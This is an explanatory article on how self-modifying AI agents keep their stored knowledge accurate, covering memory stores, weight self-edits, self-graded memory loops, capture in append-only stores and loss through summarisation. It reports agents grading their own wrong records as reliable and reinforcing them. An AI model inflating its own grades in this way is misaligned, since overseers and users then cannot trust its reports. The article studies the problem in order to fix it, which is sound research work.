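# How a self-modifying AI can keep its knowledge of the world accurate

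## Where a self-modifying system keeps its knowledge, and what can go wrong with it

A self-modifying AI system is one whose outputs change the stored notes, instructions, code or weights that shape its later behaviour. Most current examples are agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, calls tools such as search engines or databases, and keeps some of what it learned for next time. The system's world model is everything in it that represents how the world is and how the world will respond to an action. Some of this is text that a person could read, and some is stored in the weights, the billions of numerical parameters inside the language model. Whenever the system rewrites any of it, the world model can get better or worse, and the system then relies on that world model to decide what to write next.

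Suppose an agent manages the stock of a warehouse and keeps two notes, "Supplier A delivers in 2 days" and "demand is 10 units a day". It multiplies them to derive a rule, "reorder when stock falls to 20 units", because 20 units will last until the delivery arrives. The arithmetic is correct, but Supplier A really takes 9 days, so the right figure is 90. If the agent follows its rule, the shelves are empty two days after each order and stay empty for another seven, losing about 70 units of sales. The reorder rule is a derived record, one that the system inferred or summarised from other records rather than observed. If somebody later corrects the delivery time to 9 days, the rule stays at 20 units unless something connects it to the note it came from.

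### Weights, store and harness

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn on the job, puts the ways of learning into one formula. Let θ be the model's weights, s everything the agent retains outside them, and e the new experience. An update U then turns the old pair into a new one:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

An update may change θ, s or both. The outside part, s, includes the store, which is the external collection of records that the system writes to and later reads from. The harness is the editable material around the model. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every task), the accumulated memory, libraries of skills and the control code. The store is part of the harness under this definition, but it is worth treating separately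 because its entries are mostly claims about the world, while the rest of the harness consists mostly of instructions.

Editing a model's weights means changing numbers, usually through training. In SEAL, a system from 2025, the model writes its own training examples and settings, and gradient descent, the standard optimisation procedure, works out how far each parameter moves. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the training step and lets the model write new values directly. One tool it gives the model computes W − αuuᵀW, where W is a matrix of weights, u is a direction in the vectors that the model computes internally, and α is a fraction. The new matrix contributes less along that direction. Nobody could tell from the formula which of the model's beliefs, such as those about suppliers, the edit had changed. To find out, a person has to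 question the edited model, and learns only about the questions asked.

A weight edit is easy to undo by going back to a saved copy of the whole model. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) also keep each edit that their model writes as a program and a small block of numbers that a person can audit or revert. It is much harder to remove one false belief while keeping everything the model has learned since. Databases mark a deleted entry with a record called a tombstone. Weights have no equivalent, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, and an edit leaves no trace of the fact it overwrote.

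An edit to the store adds, rewrites or deletes a record. Most records are text, so a person can search for "Supplier A", find the wrong delivery time and delete it. Whether they can return the store to an earlier state depends on its design. Many stores are vector indexes, which file records by similarity of meaning. Such an index allows changes to single entries but, according to Ding and colleagues, cannot show what it held at an earlier date. An append-only log adds each change at the end and overwrites nothing, so an engineer can replay it up to any chosen moment. Neither design automatically applies changes to copies. A deletion typically removes the original record but leaves the summaries and search indexes that the system built from it. In the warehouse, the 20-unit rule would also remain.

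Edits to the harness change a prompt, a skill file or program code. These are ordinary files, so a person can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. But a single system prompt applies to every task, so a sentence that the agent added after a bad experience with one supplier will affect its dealings with all of them. Anyone can read the sentence, but it is hard to predict how it will affect tasks that the agent did not have in mind when writing it. Restoring the file also does not undo purchases that the agent made in the meantime.

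Knowledge also moves from one place to another. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a method that trains the model on its stored records. To decide whether the records can then be deleted, it compares the updated model working without them against the old model working with them. This helps guard against losing knowledge in the move, but a false note that both versions rely on could still pass. If the warehouse agent trained itself on the mistaken "2 days" and then cleared its notes, the mistake would remain in its weights, where it is hardest to find, and the only readable copy would be gone.

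### The cycle of writing, managing and reading

What links the store to behaviour is a loop. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes it as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, say a stock report. The function R reads the relevant records from the memory M. The policy π, which is the language model with its prompt, uses the input, the records and the current goals g to choose an action a. The environment then returns feedback o and perhaps a reward signal r. The function U, which here updates only the memory, produces the memory for the next step. Du stresses that U should do far more than append records; it should also summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. A mistake in any of these operations can turn a true record into a false one. Because the memory shapes the action and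 the action shapes what the agent writes next, one bad entry can affect many later steps.

In decision theory, an agent that cannot observe the true state of the world relies on a belief state, which summarises everything it has seen so far. In the textbook version, the agent revises its belief state by Bayes' rule, which prescribes exactly how far each observation should shift each belief. A language-model agent works more loosely, by compressing, filing and looking up text, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that a revision makes the agent's beliefs more accurate. Their accuracy depends heavily on the competence of the model doing the revising. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) warns that a model too weak to interpret its feedback can store misleading lessons from it.

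Ding and colleagues divide the loop into finer stages. The forward arc consists of observing, writing, validating, organising, retrieving and acting. Once the results are in, the return arc consists of updating, forgetting, auditing and rolling back. They also describe each stored item along six axes. For the reorder rule, authority is who allowed it to trigger purchases, scope is which products it covers, and mutability is whether the agent may revise it. Provenance is which notes it came from and when, recoverability is whether anyone could trace and reverse the orders it caused, and actionability is whether it is a piece of evidence or a standing command. They judge that most memory systems explicitly represent only a record's content. Of the 435 works they classified, 269 deal with retrieving and 200 with writing, but only 87 deal with validating and 27 with any kind of rollback. They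 present the collection as a scoped map of the field and don't claim it is complete, but a gap that wide is unlikely to result from how the works were selected.

### What integrity means when the files have to change

Computer security has long treated integrity as one of its three basic goals, along with confidentiality and availability. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, defines integrity as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that every transformation of the data is verifiable. It adds that information should be accurate and stay consistent over time.

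The standard tool for checking that a file hasn't changed is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, so a match with yesterday's fingerprint shows that the file is intact. This works well for installed software and for the parts of a self-modifying system that should never change, such as logs and saved copies. It is the wrong test for the system's notes, which have to change as the system learns. A matching hash would only show that the system had learned nothing since the last check. Worse, an incorrect note such as "Supplier A delivers in 2 days" will pass the check for as long as it goes uncorrected.

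Unaltered data can be badly wrong in other ways. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds while NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds. A hash of the transmitted figures would not have caught the error. The two writers distinguish the integrity of storage from that of input (the quality of what enters the system) and of processing (whether the system transforms it correctly). The warehouse agent stored its note faithfully and multiplied correctly, so its failure was one of input.

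The standard for a world model therefore has to be accuracy over time. As the system and the world change, the claims the system acts on should remain true, and it should find and correct any that become false. Du sets a similar requirement, called faithfulness, that what an agent recalls must be accurate and current, and adds that outdated or invented recall can be worse than none. This standard is harder to enforce than the security one because even a fully authorised change, such as recording a delivery time, can violate it. It is also harder to measure. Nobody can check every claim a system holds, so in practice engineers use a probe set, a fixed collection of questions with known answers, but those answers can also go out of date.

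A world model can lose accuracy in several ways, including corruption, which is a change that makes a stored representation false or misleading, whether by error or by attack. The delivery note is a clear example. The agent wrote a particular false entry to the store at a particular moment, and with good records an investigator could find the entry and when it was written.

Degradation may involve no such entry. The system loses accuracy, detail or usable knowledge over many changes, each of which may have looked reasonable. Chen and colleagues observed something of this kind in Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose weights they kept fixed. The agent first worked through 50 tasks in which users left out necessary details and it had to ask for them, then through 50 in which users supplied everything and needless questions counted against it. One of the methods they tested, GEPA, rewrites a shared strategy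 section in the system prompt. It had raised success on the ask-first tasks by 15.5 percentage points by the end of the first block, but 13 of those points were gone by the end of the second. The researchers attribute this to later edits that compress or overwrite the rules that served earlier tasks. Another method, Meta-Harness, accepts an edit only if accuracy on validation tasks improves, and it kept all of its 9.5-point gain on the ask-first tasks. However, it finished 2 points below the unedited agent on the second kind of task, and it lost more ground when the tasks moved between more distant domains. The test sets were small, at 50 tasks for each kind, and the comparison used a single model.

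Knowledge can go stale without any edit. Suppose an agent correctly records that demand is 10 units a day, and a large new customer then pushes demand to 15. The note is now false, and the right reorder level has risen from 90 to 135, although nobody has touched the file. The file's hash still matches. A gate, which is a test that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect, never runs because no one proposed a change. Only checking the world again can expose the error. The problem is common where facts change. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yadav in which standard retrieval from evolving collections returned outdated facts 15 to 40 per cent of the time.

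### How far systems modified themselves in late 2026

By late 2026 a large research literature dealt with agents that edit their store and harness, but models that write their own weight edits were still laboratory experiments. *CrystalMem* (2026) lists systems that improve without changing their weights, including MemGPT, which moves entries between the model's working context and external storage, and Voyager, which builds a library of skills through open-ended exploration. Other agents rewrite their own code. *MemCodex* (2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which grows an archive of self-modifying coding agents and validates them on benchmarks. Commercial products modify themselves in more limited ways. According to the *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Cowork and Codex learn through memory and skill workflows that their developers defined in advance, with some choice about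 what to keep. Learning from experience remained difficult even so. The best of the benchmark's 17 configurations, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels, with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with weight edits, an open model with 27 billion parameters raised its own accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen, but in five of its first eight sessions under that procedure it withdrew and left its weights unchanged. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and one with 2 billion made no edit. The work is a preprint from November 2026 that has not been independently replicated, and a gain in mathematics is weak evidence about how such an edit affects the rest of a model's knowledge.

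## How a system's own mistakes reinforce themselves

If an agent misreads something once and later treats its own note as evidence, it can fill its store with false records. This can happen without an attacker or any fault in its editing tools.

Suppose the warehouse agent reads an email in which Supplier A promises to answer queries within 2 days, and records "Supplier A delivers in 2 days". Nobody is available to check the note, so the agent grades it itself. It rereads the email, makes the same mistake and marks the note as reliable. A week later, while planning orders for a new product, it searches the store for similar cases, finds the note marked reliable, and writes a plan that assumes two-day delivery. The plan matches the store, so the agent marks the plan as reliable too. By the end of the month, a search returns the note, the plan and a summary that repeats both. The agent sees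 three records that agree, but all three come from one misread email.

This pattern predates language-model agents. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner that Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started in 2010, read web pages around the clock and sorted the phrases it found into categories. It used phrases it had already accepted to learn which sentence patterns signal a category, then used those patterns to find more phrases. The New York Times reported that year that NELL had put "Internet cookies" on its list of baked goods. Because it had also read that people delete their Internet cookies, it classified files, which people also delete, as probable baked goods. Researchers call this semantic drift, because each wrong member moves the category further from its original meaning. Mitchell had to correct the entry and restart the category.

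Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes something similar in an agent that played Pokémon. False statements about the state of the game got into the goals and summaries that the model carried from step to step, a problem the report calls context poisoning. It could take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. A related loop, which researchers call model collapse, damages a model's weights when developers train it on text that earlier models generated.

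### The Echo Gap

Many agents attach a score to each record, and the score affects which records they consult and how much they trust them. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the agent must produce that score itself. In the paper, r is the score the agent gives a record, and U is 1 if the record is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bias of the score is b = r − U, so a wrong record that the agent scores as correct (r = 1) has a bias of 1.

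They call the resulting failure the Echo Gap, and it has two conditions. First, wrong records must receive inflated grades on average. Second, the wrong records with the most inflated grades must also have the most influence on later decisions, so that the agent consults its worst mistakes most often. The first condition alone would be ordinary overconfidence, which makes the grades inaccurate but need not change what the agent does.

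To measure how often models endorse their own errors, the researchers had three models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the key. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%, and the larger GPT-5.4 accepted 41%. The researchers did not determine the right answers in quite the same way for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but the problem occurred in models from more than one developer.

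An inflated score can make an agent retrieve a wrong record more often or trust it more. Suppose the agent picks records with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored score and T sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. Raising a wrong record's score by b then multiplies its chance of selection by up to e^(b/T), which is about 7 when b = 1 and T = 0.5. An agent that searches only by similarity of meaning avoids the first problem, because the score doesn't affect what it finds. But if the score appears beside the record, the agent may still rely more on a wrong record with a high score than on one with a low score.

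Asadolahi and colleagues put the whole loop into two equations. Let p be the share of the agent's trusted records that are wrong. The first equation gives e, the probability that the agent gets its next task wrong:

e(p) = min(1, e₀ + κp)

Here e₀ is the error rate when every trusted record is correct. The coupling κ measures how much bad records hurt, as the rise in the error rate when p goes from 0 to 1. The minimum only keeps the probability from exceeding 1. The second equation gives q, the wrong share among the new records that the agent accepts as trusted:

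q(p) = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The leniency ℓ is the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and the sensitivity s is the probability that it accepts a correct one. The numerator counts the wrong answers the grader accepts, and the denominator counts all the answers it accepts. As new records accumulate, the store's composition moves towards that of the incoming records and settles where q(p) = p.

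Suppose first that the grader accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones, with s = ℓ = 0.9, e₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.6. Starting with a clean store, the agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong. The grader accepts 18 of these wrong answers and 72 of the 80 correct ones, so 20% of the trusted records are wrong. That raises the error rate on the next round to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the share of wrong records also rises to 32%. This share reaches 39%, 44% and 46% over the next three rounds and converges to p = 0.50, at which point the agent gets half its tasks wrong.

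With a stricter grader that accepts only half of the wrong answers (ℓ = 0.5), the share of bad records in the store settles at about 21% and the agent's error rate at about 33%. Feedback still raises the share of bad records, which would be only 12% if they had no influence on the agent's behaviour.

The coupling κ matters at least as much as the grader. When ℓ equals s, the resting point is e₀/(1 − κ). Raising κ from 0.6 to 0.7 moves it from 50% to 67%, and at κ = 0.8 the only resting point is 100%, where every trusted record is wrong. An agent that relies heavily on its memory is therefore more exposed to self-reinforcing mistakes than one that treats its memory as a hint.

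### Why rescaling the scores does not help

Lowering all the scores an overconfident agent gives its records can't repair the store, although statisticians routinely correct forecasts this way. Any rule based only on the score treats two records with the same score alike. If the warehouse agent gave full marks both to "Supplier A delivers in 2 days", which is false, and to "Supplier B delivers in 4 days", which is true, every such rule still gives them equal scores. If the rule also preserves the order of the scores, the agent will retrieve the same top records as before.

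Asadolahi and colleagues checked this on 50 factual records. The original grades had a rank correlation of −0.08 with the truth, and none of the ten highest-scoring records was correct. Adjustments such as subtracting the mean or compressing the range changed neither figure. Even two adjustments that the researchers fitted using the correct answers raised the correlation to only about 0.1.

Repair therefore requires information about individual records, which usually comes from a second model's assessment of them. Call this assessment V and its error ν = V − U. The Error-Independence Assumption of Asadolahi and colleagues requires that V track the truth and that ν not correlate with the agent's own bias b. If ν does correlate with b, the second model approves the mistakes it should catch.

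Their algebra makes the cost explicit. Suppose the system moves each stored score a fraction α of the way towards V, and split the judge's error into a part βb, which repeats the agent's bias, and a remainder η, which has nothing to do with it. The bias that is left afterwards is

b′ = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αη

With α = 0.5 and a judge that repeats none of the bias (β = 0), half of the original bias remains. With β = 0.8, 90% remains. With β = 1, all of it remains and the judge has only added noise. The researchers call independence a necessary condition for repair, which is a little stronger than their formula supports, since any β below 1 allows some improvement, though the improvement shrinks quickly as β rises.

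They then tried several checks on 300 records that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. The agent trusted 144 of them, but only 15 of those were correct. Before any repair, the stored scores correlated with the truth at only 0.22.

| Check | Correlation of its errors with the agent's bias | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Correlation of stored scores with the truth after repair |
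|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku answering again several times | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Looking up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The larger GPT models were better judges than the smallest one, but their errors also matched Haiku's more closely. Averaging the three did not help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between judges. When all three agreed on a verdict, they were right 21% of the time. Looking things up worked much better, probably because documents do not share the gaps in a language model's knowledge. All the outside judges came from one model family, so the test does not show whether another model's errors would have been more independent.

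### The text-to-SQL test

The same team tested a repair method, LUCID, on an agent that answers questions about databases by writing SQL queries. They used the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark built on real databases. BIRD's scorer runs the agent's query and a reference query, which the agent never saw, and compares the results. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, made a plan, wrote a query, graded its own work and stored the episode with its grade.

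LUCID's only change to this procedure is to lower the stored grade from 1 to 0 when it finds signs of a mistake. The signs are a query that crashes, times out or gives different results on two identical runs; an empty result for a question that should have an answer; and a name or other text value in the query that does not occur in the question. Such a value has often leaked in from an old record. Checking for these signs requires neither the right answer nor a model's opinion.

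The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory. Averaged over two random orderings of the questions, it answered 54.0% correctly with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. LUCID's advantage over self-grading was 1.9 points in the first ordering (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 points in the second. The interval excluded zero in both, though only narrowly in the first. Self-graded memory was still better than none, even though 42% of its trusted records were wrong.

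LUCID can help on balance even though it misses many bad records. If lowering the grade of a wrong record brings a gain g and lowering that of a good one brings a loss h, the method helps when the share of flagged records that are really wrong exceeds h/(g + h). About 90% of the records LUCID flagged were wrong, which is above the threshold of one half that applies when g and h are equal.

Asadolahi and colleagues also used this test to check their model of the loop. They measured e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values, the equations predict that 45% of trusted records will end up wrong, close to the observed 42%. Without feedback, the equations predict 28%, and the researchers take the difference as a measure of how much the errors compounded.

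That conclusion is open to doubt, because the questions used to estimate e₀ may have been easier than the rest. They were the ones for which the agent happened to retrieve only clean records, and it got 32% of them wrong. The agent without any memory got 47.6% of all questions wrong. If the same grader had judged that agent's answers, about 43% of those it accepted would have been wrong, even with no loop. Bad records went with more errors among simple, moderate and challenging questions alike, but some databases may be harder than others in ways that these labels miss. LUCID's gain is better evidence, since only the stored grades differed between the two agents, though part of that gain may come from the new information in LUCID's flags rather than from breaking a loop. The paper is a preprint and has not been independently replicated.

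### Stores that replace old records

How far errors spread also depends on whether new records replace old ones. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a store with only four slots for each task. Two slots hold evidence from successes and two from failures. In each pair, one slot is for settled lessons and the other for recent changes. A new experience updates or overwrites a slot, so the store does not grow with every attempt.

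In such a store the long-run share of errors follows from a simple balance. Let γ be the probability that a correct slot becomes wrong in one step and λ the probability that a wrong slot becomes correct. If a share x of the slots is wrong, then (1 − x)γ of them go bad in the next step and xλ recover. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal:

(1 − x)γ = xλ, and therefore x = γ/(γ + λ)

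If 5% of correct slots become wrong at each step and 20% of wrong ones recover, the store settles at 0.05/0.25, or 20% wrong. If recovery falls to 5%, it settles at 50% wrong. The store settles at the same level wherever it starts. With the first pair of rates, a store that begins 90% wrong is about 24% wrong after ten steps. Yang and colleagues treat γ, the rate at which correct slots become wrong, as an upper limit and λ, the recovery rate, as a lower one, so their formula gives a ceiling on the error share.

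The result depends on both rates staying constant, and the Echo Gap suggests that they won't. An agent that reads false records writes more false ones, so γ should rise with x. If γ were 0.05 + 0.2x in the example, the store would settle at about 39% wrong instead of 20%. Replacement guarantees that the store can recover from errors only as long as corrections keep arriving.

Yang and colleagues also identify a way for bad records to gain credit even when outcomes are judged correctly. An agent usually retrieves several records at once, and if the task succeeds, all of them share the reward. Suppose the warehouse agent would meet its targets on 60% of days without a certain note and 55% with it, so the note does slight harm. But the agent retrieves it mostly on quiet days, when it succeeds 75% of the time. The note therefore appears to improve on the 60% baseline, and the agent uses it more.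 The researchers call this the memory-reward trap. Collecting more results this way only makes the estimate of the misleading 75% more precise. To find the note's real effect, the agent would have to compare similar days with and without it.

Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, work out a similar balance for a store that prunes. Their agent operates Android phones, saves sequences of actions that worked, and replays them when a similar task comes up. Let p_fail be the probability that a new sequence is bad, P_TP the probability that a verifier rejects a bad sequence on reuse, and P_FN the probability that it rejects a good one. In the long run,

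bad/good = (p_fail/(1 − p_fail)) × (P_FN/P_TP)

With p_fail = 0.4, P_TP = 0.8 and P_FN = 0.2, about 14% of the stored sequences are bad. To lower that share, Mi and colleagues delete a sequence only after it fails three checks. They argue this cuts the rate of wrongful deletions from P_FN to P_FN³, here from 20% to 0.8%.

The calculation assumes that the three checks err independently, which the verifier's instructions make unlikely. The verifier must treat the agent's own account of what it did as the primary source of truth, and assume success unless the final screenshot clearly contradicts that account. A mistake that looks plausible in the account could therefore pass every time. The cube is also a problem because the published algorithm counts failures over a sequence's whole life and does not reset the count after a success. A good sequence with a 20% chance of rejection then lasts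 15 reuses on average instead of 5, and a bad one with an 80% chance lasts 3.75 instead of 1.25. Both last three times as long, so the ratio between them does not change.

One of the team's test runs may show the effect of reusing a bad record. An agent running on Qwen3-30B had to find which to-do items were due on a given date. In the first round it worked everything out afresh and succeeded. In the third it took every action from memory, finished in a third of the time and failed. Mi and colleagues believe it had retrieved a record that matched the task perfectly but contained a wrong fact, perhaps a date from an earlier run. The agent succeeded again in the fourth and fifth rounds, which they credit to their pruning. That explanation fits the results, but in the fourth round the agent took 80% of its actions from memory, the same share as in the second round, when it failed.

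### Stores that only append

Some designers prefer a store that never deletes anything, partly because it preserves a full history. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested what happens when an agent keeps adding its own answers to such a store. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared methods for editing prompts.)

The experiment starts with a store of ten records about one invented fact, such as a figure of 68.91 million for a made-up company. In the main version, nine of the ten records give a false figure that differs by one digit. At each step, the agent receives eight records chosen at random, answers a plain question about the figure, and adds its answer to the store as a new record. After 150 steps, the store holds 160 records. The agent is never told which figure is true or warned that records may be wrong. Because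 the fact is invented, the model cannot know the answer from its training, and the researchers can trace every false record.

Nothing is ever deleted, so the one true record survives and at most 159 of the 160 records can be false. A run could end anywhere between that limit and a store that is almost entirely true, but most ended near one of these extremes. Of 220 runs with five small and mid-sized models, 173 ended with mostly false records, which the researchers call capture, while 39 ended with a large majority of true ones and 8 ended in between. The final share of false records averaged 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten points of that average.

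Two runs of Gemma 3 27B both had the false figure in seven of their first eight records but ended very differently. In one, the model answered with the true figure anyway, did so in 148 of 150 steps, and ended with 7% false records. In the other, it copied the false figure, did so in nearly every later step, and ended with 99.4% false records, the highest share possible. The researchers found that the direction a run had taken after two or three steps usually predicted the outcome.

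Which of the two ends a run reaches depends on how readily the model copies what it reads. Chen and colleagues measure this with a copy function, c(φ), the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the records in front of it are false. If f is the false share of the whole store, n its size, and c(f) the copy probability averaged over random draws, then the expected change in f per step is about (c(f) − f)/n. The false share therefore tends to fall when the model repeats falsehoods less often than they occur in the store. Four of the five models were self-cleaning in this sense at the starting point, but most of their runs still ended in capture. The direction of the average change therefore does not determine where a single run ends, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain the split.

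To test whether the copy function alone could explain the capture rates, the researchers replaced each model with a random device that copied at the measured rates. With rates from the same 44 topics as the real runs, the simulation came close to every model's capture rate. With rates from only three topics, it failed badly. For Gemma, it predicted capture in 9% of runs, compared with 68% in the real runs.

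The researchers also ran larger models, because small models and an invented company might exaggerate the danger. They predicted capture in fewer than half of the runs, but it occurred in 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

They also replaced the invented company with 36 real facts about capitals from Wikidata, the open database behind Wikipedia, and used another real capital as each planted falsehood. The models' existing knowledge helped them resist the falsehood. When all eight records were false, models copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best, compared with 100% for the invented company.

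A model's knowledge makes it less likely to copy a false record, but doesn't change the copy probability above which a falsehood spreads. When a small share f of the records is false, a random draw of eight contains a false one with a probability of about 8f. If the model copies a lone false record with probability c, it writes a new false record with a probability of about 8fc. This equals f when c = 1/8, so the falsehood spreads if c is higher and fades if it is lower. Comparing the measured c with this threshold correctly indicated whether the falsehood would spread or fade in 353 of 360 runs on real facts.

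An append-only store has the advantage of keeping true records even as false ones accumulate. When 90% of the records are false, a random draw of eight still includes at least one true record 57% of the time. Chen and colleagues built stores like this and asked four models the same question eight times, with a fresh draw each time. A single answer was right in 13 to 23% of cases, but at least one of the eight was right in 63 to 75%. A low test score on such a store therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, although the agent can't tell which of its eight answers is right.

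### Four attempts to steer the outcome

The researchers tried four interventions, and wrote down before each one what result would count as success.

The first was grounding, which means adding records that are known to be true. Each grounded run received 15 of them. Runs ended in capture 20% of the time when the true records came in the first 15 steps, 33% when they were evenly spaced, and 40% when they came in the last 15 steps, compared with 47% without grounding. Timing matters because adding a true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), which is a large cut only when n is small. Fifteen true records added at the start reduce the false share of a store from 90% to 36%. Added at the end, when the store already holds 145 records, they reduce it only to 82%. With 45 true records, the gap was wider, with 7% capture for early grounding and 47% for late. For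 the warehouse, early grounding would mean phoning Supplier A in the first week, before the agent has built anything on its note.

The second was a consistency gate, which admits a new record only if it agrees with the majority. When the store began mostly true, the gate did no harm and sometimes helped. When the store began mostly false, the gate blocked corrections and admitted the falsehood, and every model ended with about 99.3% false records. Agreement with existing records is a poor test if the agent wrote most of them itself. This gate was very simple, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that gates that weigh several kinds of evidence would fail the same way.

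In the third, the agent had a single extra slot holding its own previous answer, which it read in place of one of its usual lines. This seemed to help when most of the store was true at the start, but the result missed the team's own standard in one of three sets of runs. When most of the store was false at the start, the slot made no clear difference.

The fourth intervention marked each record with its source. The team expected the marks to make models more sceptical of bad records, but they did not. A mark changed the outcome only when it correlated with whether the record was true. The marks in this store had no such correlation, because the agent's own records were correct about as often as the records it had read. Knowing that the agent wrote a record is useful only if its records differ in reliability from the others. The team also proposed that the effect would grow steadily with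 the correlation between mark and truth, but withdrew this claim when new tests contradicted it in all five models.

### How far the results carry

The most serious limit of this study is that it retrieves records at random, whereas real agents usually search by similarity. When Chen and colleagues switched to a similarity search, capture fell from 53% of runs to 3% with one false record in ten at the start, but rose from 93% to 100% with nine in ten. The search returned the same eight records at every step, so whichever answer was ahead at the start took over the store. Similarity search would therefore help an agent that starts with sound records and harm one whose first notes are wrong. The comparison rests on two models with ten runs per condition. In this experiment no search method could have favoured the true records, because nothing in the question indicates which figure is right.

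Chen and colleagues also withdrew several of their own claims, mainly because they had started with three runs per model. Each run uses a different invented fact, and the choice of fact greatly affects the result. Without any intervention, the rate of capture was 47% in the first 15 runs and 79% in the later 220. The advantage of early grounding over late held up in a repeat with 220 runs for each schedule, but the individual percentages above are rough. The first runs also suggested that a model's copying in the opening steps almost perfectly predicted how it ranked for capture, but with more runs the relationship became too weak to rely on. The researchers had explained the early decision by the small size of the store at the start, then proved that this cannot account for it, and they have no other explanation. Of the 87 results they list and grade, they mark 37 as withdrawn, failed, undecidable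 or otherwise qualified. This candour makes the remaining results easier to trust, but the study is a preprint, and they plan to release the code and the success criteria only once a journal or conference accepts it.

Real stores also tend to fall between the two designs. Many never delete records but let the agent see only a limited window of them, so old truths remain stored but don't affect what the agent does. Neither the balance formula for replacement nor the ceiling for append-only stores describes this case, and Chen and colleagues list a measurement that covers both designs as future work.

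## How summarising and rewriting notes loses knowledge

An agent can lose knowledge when it rewrites its notes, even if it judges its own work fairly. Many agents regularly use a language model to shorten or merge their notes, then replace the originals with the shorter text.

Agents summarise and rewrite their notes because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and each reading costs money. Suppose an agent adds 500 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) to its history at each step and rereads the whole history every time. The total it reads grows with the square of the number of steps, reaching about 2.5 million tokens after 100 steps and about 10 million after 200. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. An agent that kept its entire history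 read 1.08 million tokens per attempt. When it could save key facts and clear the rest, it read 314,000 and got about as many answers right.

### What a rewrite removes

Suppose the warehouse agent shortens one of its notes three times, each time working from the latest version.

| Version | Text of the note | What the rewrite dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "3 March, by phone: Ana at Supplier A thinks small orders might take 2 days once the new depot opens. Order 4417 took 9 days." | |
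| First rewrite | "Supplier A expects to deliver small orders in 2 days from its new depot. A recent order took 9." | The date, Ana, the order number, "thinks" and "might" |
| Second rewrite | "Supplier A delivers small orders in 2 days, down from 9." | The depot, and the fact that 2 days is a forecast |
| Third rewrite | "Supplier A delivers in 2 days." | The limit to small orders, and the 9 days |

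Each version looks like a reasonable summary of the one before, but the last contradicts the only delivery time that anyone measured. The agent will now reorder at 20 units instead of 90. The first rewrite dropped the order number, which would have let somebody check the real delivery time. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can score well on tests of recall and still lose the identifier or date that a later action needs.

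*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) explains the loss with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be the original text, Z a summary computed from it, and A the answer to some later question. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. No amount of further rewriting can recover the 9 days from the third version. The agent would have to find the original or time another delivery. A summary can still be useful, because a model may find a short note easier to apply. But the agent must decide what to cut before it knows what it will need, and later questions often depend on exact values, units, dates and negations that seemed minor at the time.

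When a summary leaves out a fact, a model relying on it can also give a wrong answer, when giving no answer would have been safer. In a case from *MemFolder* (2026), a model had to compress twelve records about a person into at most 74 tokens. It used only 44 and left out one of the six distinct facts. A second model, which saw only the compressed text, was then asked what the person valued in relation to mental health. It answered "sharing stories", which came from a neighbouring fact.

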